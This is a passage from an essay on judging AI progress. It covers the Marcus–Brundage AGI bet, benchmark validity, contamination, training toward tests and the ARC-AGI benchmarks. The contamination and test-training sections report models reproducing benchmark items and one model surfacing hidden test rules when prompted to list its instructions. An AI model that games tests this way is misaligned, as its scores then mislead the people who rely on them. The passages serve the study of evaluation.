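Marcus can fairly object to the human guidance, because the 2024 bet already required discoveries made "with little or no human involvement". He also argues that Claude wouldn't have needed any guidance if AGI had arrived, but that doesn't follow. Almost nobody could prove the Riemann hypothesis, even with help, so an AI that only matched people across mental work would probably have needed help too.

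The comparison with Deep Blue is only partly right. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, while Claude models also write software and play video games. Marcus's point about checking is stronger. An AI that can automatically check every step may do brilliantly in mathematics but much less well in fields without such checks. Comparable success in one of those fields would be much better evidence of broad ability.

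### What a failure shows

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester did too little to elicit it. Elicitation means trying to get a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions and enough time to reason.

Suppose it is equally likely that today's AI can or can't do some task. A tester uses the best model and gets the best performance out of it, so if AI can do the task, the model has only a 10% chance of failing. If AI can't do it, the model is certain to fail. A failure is then 10 times as likely if AI can't do the task as if it can (a likelihood ratio of 10), so it raises the probability that AI can't from 50% to 91%. Now suppose the tester uses an old model without tools, which would fail 80% of the time even if today's best AI could do the task. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, and a failure raises the probability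 only from 50% to 56%.

Academic papers often test older models. For *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They used an AI model to read the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. For 12,668 of these, they measured the gap between the best model in the paper and the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

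The median gap was 10.45 points, so the typical paper was behind by about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap also grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is quite uncertain, because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave a testing date. For the rest, they assumed testing happened 180 days before publication, or when the model came out if that was later. The median gap is 14.84 points if they assume no delay and 3.83 if they assume a year. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median was 3.52. Some gap is expected, since no paper can test a model better than the best one available, but even 3.52 points is nearly half the distance between those two Claude models.

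Many papers also left out how they tested the model. Among papers that tested models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated in the full text whether it was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models in the study. A reader who sees that "AI fails at diagnosis" may not know that the researchers tested a small, outdated model without tools.

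Papers with negative conclusions were no further behind than papers with positive ones (the estimated difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20), so the data don't show that sceptics deliberately picked weak models. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models, so they don't know how many failures would have become successes. An old model's failure is weak evidence of what newer models can do, whereas if an old model succeeds, newer ones can probably do the task too.

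### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

The ten tasks are an attempt to agree on the evidence before it exists. Marcus and Brundage expected four of the tasks to be within reach of ordinary adults, two to need experts and four to test the most capable people. They apparently listed them in that order:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters<br>2. Do much the same for a new novel<br>3. Write biographies and obituaries to the standard of *New York Times* obituaries, without making things up<br>4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
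| Experts | 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases<br>6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| The most capable people | 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books<br>8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays<br>9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries<br>10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check |

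Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Someone taking Brundage's side purely for money would have to be about 91% confident of winning. Forecasters were much less confident in Brundage. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

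A panel of judges that both men must accept will decide the bet. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to a task, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. The bet excludes physical tasks such as cooking. After the mathematician Litt raised concerns about the tenth task, the two men softened it to 20 papers from different areas whose proofs rely mainly on results already in formal libraries. The AI must get all 20 right.

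Only seven tasks remain without tasks 7 to 9, so an AI can't complete eight without producing a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. Hardly any person could do that, which supports Forrester's complaint that the bet tests for superintelligence. This difficulty also makes a pass much more informative than a fail. Suppose an AI as capable as ordinary people across mental work had a 30% chance of passing, and a less capable AI had a 2% chance. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a pass would raise the probability that the AI is the more capable one to 94%, but a fail would lower it only to 42%.

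The judges don't have to rule until after the end of 2027. In September, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, but at least two seem closer to success than that suggests. Astra did very well on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, though those are much simpler than most commercial games. It also formalised OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which is the kind of work the tenth task requires, though the task requires 20 proofs and this was one. Under the terms, AI can also succeed at a task that nobody has tried if the judges decide that it was technically feasible, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't settle whether AI has succeeded.

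### Other milestones and forecasts

A milestone can be clear and still be a poor test. A program called Racter met the milestone "an AI publishes a book" in 1984, but people were interested in the book mainly because a computer had written it.

A test is harder to pass without general intelligence if it requires several different abilities in the same system. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes four requirements that the forecasting site Metaculus set for the first general AI: pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine, assemble a model car, answer difficult questions in many fields, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level coding problems. A narrow system might meet any one of these requirements but would be unlikely to meet all four. The drawback is that an AI could match people at all mental work and still fail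 because it couldn't assemble the car.

Another way is to keep the tasks secret until the test. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026) proposes giving an AI or a skilled professional a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. A judge then designs several days of work for them, which might include training. Developers would know the format but couldn't practise the particular tasks.

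A person can also use their own job as the test. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the author counted a task as done only if the output was good enough to use. He or she gave AI a 5% chance of writing a publishable article from supplied data by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029. The standard is demanding and close to real work, but it depends on one person's taste.

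Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how such forecasts can work out. In January the blog's author made two predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year in each of five areas, one with about an 80% chance and one with about a 20% chance. By 13 August they stood as follows:

| Area | 80% forecast | 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: **met** | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: **not met** |
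| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: **unclear** | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: **not met** |
| Video | Make a four-minute film with a plot: **not met, but close** | Make a film of festival standard, over ten minutes long: **not met** |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game: **probably met** | Make a much better and longer one: **not met** |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: **met** | Write a paper fit for a top journal: **unclear** |

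Even a prediction made in advance can leave room for argument. The author at first counted the journal paper forecast as a success because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions. Other people then doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper. The forecast required a paper, but the author had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

Overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than the author had expected. Planned Obsolescence adds that the author chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Success on such tasks can therefore exaggerate progress on everything else.

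A few chosen forecasts can't show whether people generally expect too much of AI or too little. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) argues that forecasts have generally underestimated the pace of AI progress recently. In August 2025 Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions, all too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The Ledger tracks the loudest public predictions, while Todd looked mostly at surveys and forecasting panels, so each could be right about its own sample.

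### What would change each side's mind

People sometimes change their minds about AI quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

Marcus has said that success on eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, which is more than most critics have done. But that standard is so high that it would help if he also named a lesser result that would make him think broad ability more likely. His own arguments suggest reliable success on open-ended work where no computer can check the answer, without an expert guiding each step. Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is harder to test, because he hasn't said what work would show one.

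Brundage has committed himself to a result that would count against his view, since he loses the bet if AI does fewer than eight tasks. Brockman and Huang haven't named such a result, though candidates are easy to think of. Planned Obsolescence judged in August that AI still clearly couldn't organise a 100-guest wedding by itself, even though doing so would be profitable. Many people manage this without training. If the best agents kept failing at it despite good tools and a reasonable budget, that would be hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is already as capable as people across the range of mental work.

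## What a benchmark score does and does not measure

Benchmark tasks are usually much more clearly defined than real-world tasks such as organising a wedding, but people use the scores to draw conclusions about much broader abilities, such as reasoning or programming skill.

Suppose a language model correctly answers 90 out of 100 legal questions, each of which comes with the legal text it depends on. Before a law firm can conclude that it should use the model, someone has to establish several things:

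| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model got 90 of these questions right. | An answer key and a scoring rule that work |
| It would get about 90% of similar questions right. | A fair sample of such questions, which the model hasn't seen before |
| It is good at legal reasoning. | Evidence that the test measures legal reasoning and not something else |
| It would do well on other legal tasks, such as finding the relevant law itself. | Results on those tasks |
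| It would help the firm produce good work. | Results from the firm's own cases, with its own tools and lawyers |

Benchmark scoring often goes wrong. Chen and Sun (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied three benchmarks that test whether AI agents can make software run faster. They ran the official solutions to all 740 tasks on four common types of cloud machine. The solutions met the benchmark's own rules on all four for 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and only 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf, where many official solutions barely changed the running time. Scoring can also be too generous. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks.

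A score of 90 out of 100 questions estimates a model's accuracy on similar questions, with a margin of error from chance alone of about six percentage points either way. That margin assumes the questions are a random sample of their kind, which they rarely are. The AIME, a school mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that a high score on such problems wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

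### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly and researchers have to infer it from tests. They look for several kinds of evidence:

- **Content:** the test covers the whole ability, including the parts that are hard to score. A test of legal reasoning that asked only about contracts would do badly here.
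- **Criterion:** scores agree with an outside standard, such as expert lawyers' ratings of the model's work or the number of mistakes it later makes in use.
- **Convergent:** scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability.
- **Discriminant:** scores are less closely related to scores on tests of different abilities. If a legal reasoning test ranked models in the same order as a general knowledge quiz, it might just be measuring knowledge.

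Bean and colleagues reviewed how often the designers of language-model benchmarks provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model left 522. A team of 29 experts then read those papers, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each benchmark defined, tested and scored the ability it was meant to measure.

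Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a widely agreed definition. Nearly half of the papers (46.6%) gave no evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

The 53.4% figure for papers that gave evidence is generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want. A contested definition isn't always the designer's fault, since some concepts, such as "harmlessness", have no agreed definition. The experts' judgements are also somewhat uncertain. Two experts independently read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark without validation may still be a good test, but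 its users have no particular reason to think so.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked directly for convergent and discriminant evidence. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably, and grouped the rest by the ability each was supposed to measure. They then checked how similarly the remaining benchmarks ranked the models.

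Tests of the same capability mostly agreed, which is convergent evidence that they measure the same thing. But reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as closely as with other reasoning tests, so there was little discriminant evidence that the two kinds measure different things. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

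BBQ, a popular test of bias, may mostly measure reasoning. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy scores on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than they tracked scores on other bias tests.

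The method can distinguish some abilities. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests that check whether they also refuse harmless ones, as the designers of those tests intended. But Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for a general ability that might raise scores on every test. If there is one, scores on reasoning and knowledge tests would rise and fall together even if each test measured exactly what its name suggests. A high score on a reasoning test is therefore weak evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular, though it may be decent evidence that the model is capable in general.

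### Goodman's riddle

Even a well-validated test covers only some of the cases people want to know about. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why drawing conclusions about the untested cases is harder than it looks.

Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined before some time *t* is green. This seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Now call an object "grue" if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is also grue, so the same observations fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. That hypothesis predicts that the next emerald examined after *t* will be blue. We can't tell from the observations alone which hypothesis to use for that emerald.

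Reynolds (2026) applies the riddle to AI in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. The model's 90 correct answers fit the description "good at legal reasoning", but they also fit "good at recognising familiar types of legal question". The two descriptions imply the same performance on the test, but different performance when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires the model to find the current law, compare sources and cite them. A thousand more questions of the same type would do little to show which description is right, because the model's answers would be about equally likely under either one.

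Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have already used in many successful predictions, such as "green" rather than "grue". He called this entrenchment, and it works less well for AI. "Good at legal reasoning" has a long record of success in predictions about people, because someone who does well in a law exam can usually do other legal work. It has no such record for machines, and chess programs showed that what holds for people may not hold for machines.

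Reynolds draws the more modest lesson that anyone who makes a projection, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, should say which unobserved cases it covers. Other people can then test the model on cases where the rival descriptions disagree. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a benchmark is valid in general. The same score might be good evidence of how well a model would answer further questions from the same source, but poor evidence of how well it would do legal research.

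### When two sound studies don't add up

A firm might try to get from the test to its own work by combining studies. One study shows that the model does well on legal questions, another shows that lawyers catch most of the mistakes in AI drafts, and together they seem to show that the final work will be good. Reynolds argues that this doesn't follow, and states the principle as:

Warr(*C*₁) ∧ Warr(*C*₂) ⇏ Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁)

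Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are two inferences, *C*₂ ∘ *C*₁ is *C*₁ followed by *C*₂, and "Warr" means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for its purpose. Evidence can be good enough for each inference separately but not for the two combined.

In one of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the text is supplied. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches a legal database. Both findings are true, but neither study checked whether the application misses important cases. If it missed a decisive case on 20% of requests and nothing in the draft revealed the gap, a fifth of the final memos would be seriously wrong.

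Two studies can also cover exactly the same systems and requests and still mislead when someone combines them. Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos, and the same lawyers review them all. The figures are invented:

| | Lower-scoring system | Higher-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 40 | 10 |
| Defects the lawyers catch | 38 | 7 |
| Defects expected to remain, at a 90% catch rate | 4 | 1 |
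| Defects that actually remain | 2 | 3 |

The benchmark correctly predicts which system writes fewer defective drafts, and the lawyers catch 90% of the defects overall (45 of 50). Yet the lower-scoring system leads to better final memos. This could happen if its defects are mostly invented citations, which are easy to catch, while the higher-scoring system's defects are mostly omissions of relevant cases. To predict the final result, the firm needs the catch rate for each system. If *B* is the benchmark score, *D* the state of the draft and *Z* the state of the final memo, this means P(*Z* | *D*, *B*), but a review study that pools the systems gives only P(*Z* | *D*).

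Something similar has happened with commercial legal research tools. Companies advertised them as free of hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements presented as fact, because the tools drew on trusted legal databases. Reynolds cites a preregistered 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found that the companies had offered no empirical evidence for this claim. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. A good database doesn't guarantee that the AI will find the right document or describe it correctly.

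A law firm can avoid this whole chain of inferences by testing the model on a sample of the firm's own requests and counting the errors in the final memos. That wouldn't show whether the model has a general ability to reason about law, but the firm doesn't need to know. Someone who claims that AGI has arrived can't do the same, because the claim covers the whole range of mental work, and nobody can sample all of that.

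### Contamination

Contamination may have inflated Astra's score on ExploitBench. It is hard for outsiders to rule out because they usually can't inspect a company's training data, so they often have to trust the company. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark whose hardest tier Astra later saturated. The two organizations agreed to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody else could easily check whether OpenAI kept that promise, though this doesn't show that OpenAI broke it.

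One way to detect contamination is to let a model keep writing after it has answered a question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tried this on four base models, which have been trained on a large body of text but not yet trained further to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question. Some models answered it and then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of that material was in the input.

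ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their official solutions. It even copied a spelling mistake. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To see how much this might matter, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every question it had reproduced as wrong:

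| Base model | Original average | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |

After adjustment, ERNIE drops from first place to last. This adjustment is harsh, since a model might have been able to solve some of these questions even if it had not seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66, which is surely too low an estimate of its programming ability. Without contamination, its average would probably be between the original and adjusted averages.

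The check can also miss contamination, because it counts only exact copies. *CleanScore* (2026) notes that rephrased or translated test questions can get past developers' filters for matching text. A method that doesn't depend on exact copies is to check whether a model does better on one benchmark than its results on comparable benchmarks would suggest. *CleanScore* describes a trial of such a method on deliberately contaminated models. The estimated inflation was 0.187 for models trained on the test set and about zero (−0.012) for models trained only on the legitimate practice questions.

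Contamination isn't universal, though. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence of it in leading models' scores on the 2025 AIME.

### Training toward the test

A developer can also raise a score without using the test questions, by training on very similar problems or tuning the model to whatever the scoring rule rewards. One way to detect this is to change the tasks slightly and see whether the score drops. A skilled programmer who can complete a task should still be able to complete it when the instructions require lowercase filenames.

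MaxxBench alters 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's designers wrote its tasks from scratch to limit contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared two models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Each model kept about four fifths of its original score, so most of the ability carried over. Some of the drop might also come from altered tasks being harder than the originals.

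Kimi K3.1 Pro may have learned from the test itself. One task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, is to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, its answer included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the instructions don't mention any. Those ranges could be guesses based on choral convention. But apparent hidden rules also appeared in the model's output during normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An AI judge counted these cases, so the exact numbers are less certain than the difference.

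Another method is to let every model practise before the test, so that none has an advantage from familiarity. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) did this for two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA. Before the practice, the two benchmarks often ranked models differently, and afterwards their rankings were much more similar. Some of the original differences between models therefore probably came from how much relevant practice each had already had.

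### Selective reporting

A company's published scores can all be accurate and still give too favourable a picture of its models. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that companies can publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave out the rest. Branford and Kraft describe a more serious case at Meta, whose former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A reader who took the results to describe one model would have credited it with a combination of strengths that no single model had shown.

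Outsiders can detect some selective reporting by checking the baseline score as well as the headline score. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers in 2025 that reported improving a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They found that the papers gave much lower scores for the models before this training than other sources had reported. The improvements disappeared when the trained models were compared with the higher baseline scores.

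It is harder to tell how much selective reporting distorts the overall picture of AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities from nine benchmarks that leading AI companies had reported at least once, and again from ten that they hadn't. If the companies were training for the benchmarks they report, or publishing only their best results, their models should look better on the first nine. The difference wasn't statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it doesn't support the idea that companies' reported gains are mostly an illusion.

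### How well scores predict other scores

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that, whatever each test measures, the results agree closely. A model's score on one benchmark is a good guide to its score on another, which would not be true if scores mostly reflected contamination and the quirks of individual tests.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering areas including mathematics, coding, tool use and general knowledge. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the other half and from other models' results. The median error was about 4.6 points on benchmarks mostly scored out of 100. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time.

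A harder version of the test, run on 27 models, used only data from models released before the one being predicted. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These figures understate how far off the predictions were, because the known scores counted as predictions with no error. If a model had 25 scores and ten were known, ten of the 25 errors would be zero, and the median would be the third smallest of the 15 genuine errors. The 4.6-point figure doesn't have this problem.

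Results for AI agents are similar. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) predicted agents' scores on each of 54 measures from their scores on the others, with a typical error of 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores are also somewhat predictable from earlier models. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score developers could reach with a given amount of computing power. Estimates from earlier models held up well for later ones on four of six benchmarks, but later models did better than expected on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

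This is good evidence that scores reflect more than performance on individual tests. It also supports one of the inferences in the legal example, from a score on one set of tasks to performance on others, at least when those others resemble existing benchmarks. A model that does well on several tests will probably do well on a similar one, even if nobody can say exactly which ability any of them measures.

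Goodman's riddle still applies, because scores would rise together whether newer models had broader ability or developers were training each new model on more of the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that finding out where a model fails, or how it handles new kinds of data, still requires running a test. Their method also needs other models' results on a benchmark to predict a new model's score, so it doesn't work for a benchmark that no model has taken.

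A better test would be to use existing benchmark scores to predict how current models will do on a new kind of task before any of them has tried it. Accurate predictions would suggest broad ability, while results much worse than predicted would suggest narrow training. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so researchers should have plenty of chances to run this test as they design replacements.

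## Tests designed to require generalisation

The ARC-AGI benchmarks come close to that kind of test. François Chollet designed the series so that a system that had only practised familiar tasks would fail. Each puzzle or game is meant to be new to the AI and to need very little outside knowledge. Leading models did badly on every version at first. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. People disagree about how much of that rise came from better generalisation.

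### Chollet's theory of measurement

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued against measuring skill, because developers can use training data or hand-written rules to make a system skilled at almost any single task without making it able to do anything else. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, for example, practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years and could still play only a small fraction of the game's characters.

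His alternative measure, how efficiently a system acquires new skills, has three main terms:

- **Priors:** the relevant knowledge a system has before it meets the task, including anything its developer built in.
- **Experience:** the relevant information it takes in while learning the task.
- **Generalisation difficulty:** how much of a good solution goes beyond what the training examples already give away.

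If we leave out some weighting, a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is the average, across the tasks it learns to do, of:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems learn to solve the same puzzle. The first starts with a little general knowledge and sees three examples. If its priors are 0.2, its experience is 0.1 and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6, its score is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2. The second has practised on a million similar puzzles, and its priors and experience add up to 0.95. Those puzzles contain nearly everything it needs to solve the new one, so the generalisation difficulty is only 0.05. Its score is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05, even though it also solves the puzzle.

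Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real AI system, because Chollet defined them using the length of the shortest computer program for a task, and no general method can find that length. He therefore tried to design tests that would keep priors and experience small for everyone.

Chollet distinguished several degrees of generalisation. A program that looks up every move of noughts and crosses in a table doesn't generalise at all. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar kind, as an image classifier does with new photographs of cats. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of situations, including ones the designers didn't foresee, as a robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would. Extreme generalisation means handling new kinds of task that have only abstract similarities to earlier ones. The only examples he knew of were living things, above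 all people.

It also matters whether the task is new to the developer. A developer who has seen the task may have built in what the AI needs, even if the AI hasn't seen it. Chollet calls the ability to handle tasks that are new to both "developer-aware generalisation".

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the first two ARC-AGI tests. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, that show a "before" and an "after". The test-taker must work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules use only ideas that children have by about the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. Two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

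The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. During the 2024 competition the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). Much of that progress came from test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on each puzzle's examples during the test. Larger training runs alone hardly improved language models' scores. Those scores rose sharply in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. ARC Prize considers detecting that change the benchmark's main achievement.

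Very small systems have also done fairly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, with only 76,000, scored 20% with no training before the test. It starts from random parameter values and learns each puzzle from that puzzle's examples. CompressARC is very efficient by Chollet's measure, since it begins with almost no knowledge and learns from almost no data, but it can only do grid puzzles. A high score on a test of learning efficiency is therefore weak evidence of generality unless the tasks are very varied.

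ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but more complicated rules. People take about 300 seconds to solve an average puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tested each puzzle on two to ten ordinary people and kept it only if at least two solved it. It describes the test as 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve every puzzle.

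The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Entrants couldn't use a leading commercial model, because entries have to run offline on limited hardware. A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the 2025 winner's score on the private puzzles. A model that small can't store much knowledge about anything else, so a score in the thirties is now weak evidence of broad ability.

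### Overfitting without seeing the answers

Chollet and colleagues had concluded by the end of 2025 that leading models were overfitting to the format. Overfitting usually means memorising training examples instead of learning the general pattern. Private puzzles protect against that, but not against what they call knowledge-dependent overfitting. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers automatically, then train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After the model has trained on millions of these puzzles, a private puzzle is no longer very different from the ones it has practised.

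When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This shows that the model had learned from ARC material, but not how much that raised its score, since anyone can study the public puzzles and knowing the colours doesn't reveal a private puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues, who reported this evidence, say they can't measure the effect or tell whether it was deliberate.

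*Continual-ARC* (2026) gives a better idea of how much practice can help. Its practice and held-out tasks use different rules, but all the rules come from a single library of 160 basic functions. Before training on the practice tasks, a Qwen model solved 18 or 31 of the 100 held-out tasks, depending on the software around it. Afterwards it solved 47 to 52. Some of the gain came from learning to use the software, but the model also got better at ARC puzzles it had never seen, which is generalisation, though probably only the local kind.

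### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring rule

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with games. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of them: 25 public, 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private for the competition. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and has up to seven possible actions, but nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

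To guard against overfitting, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics, so that practising on the public games would help less.

ARC Prize tested 486 people on 414 candidate games. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level.

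The scoring rule rewards learning a game in few actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI finishes it in *a* actions, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)². With a baseline of 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 40 scores 6.25%. In official runs, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human median, which here would be 50 actions, and an unfinished level scores zero.

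Only moves in the game count, so a system can think and run code without lowering its score. Later levels have more weight: in a five-level game, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last five fifteenths. A system can earn extra credit for beating the baseline on a level, but its score for the whole game can't exceed 100%. The paper gives two different limits for that credit. Its formula limits *h*/*a* to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows about 132% for a level, while its text gives a maximum of 115%. The difference matters only for a system that beats the baseline on some levels and falls short of it on others.

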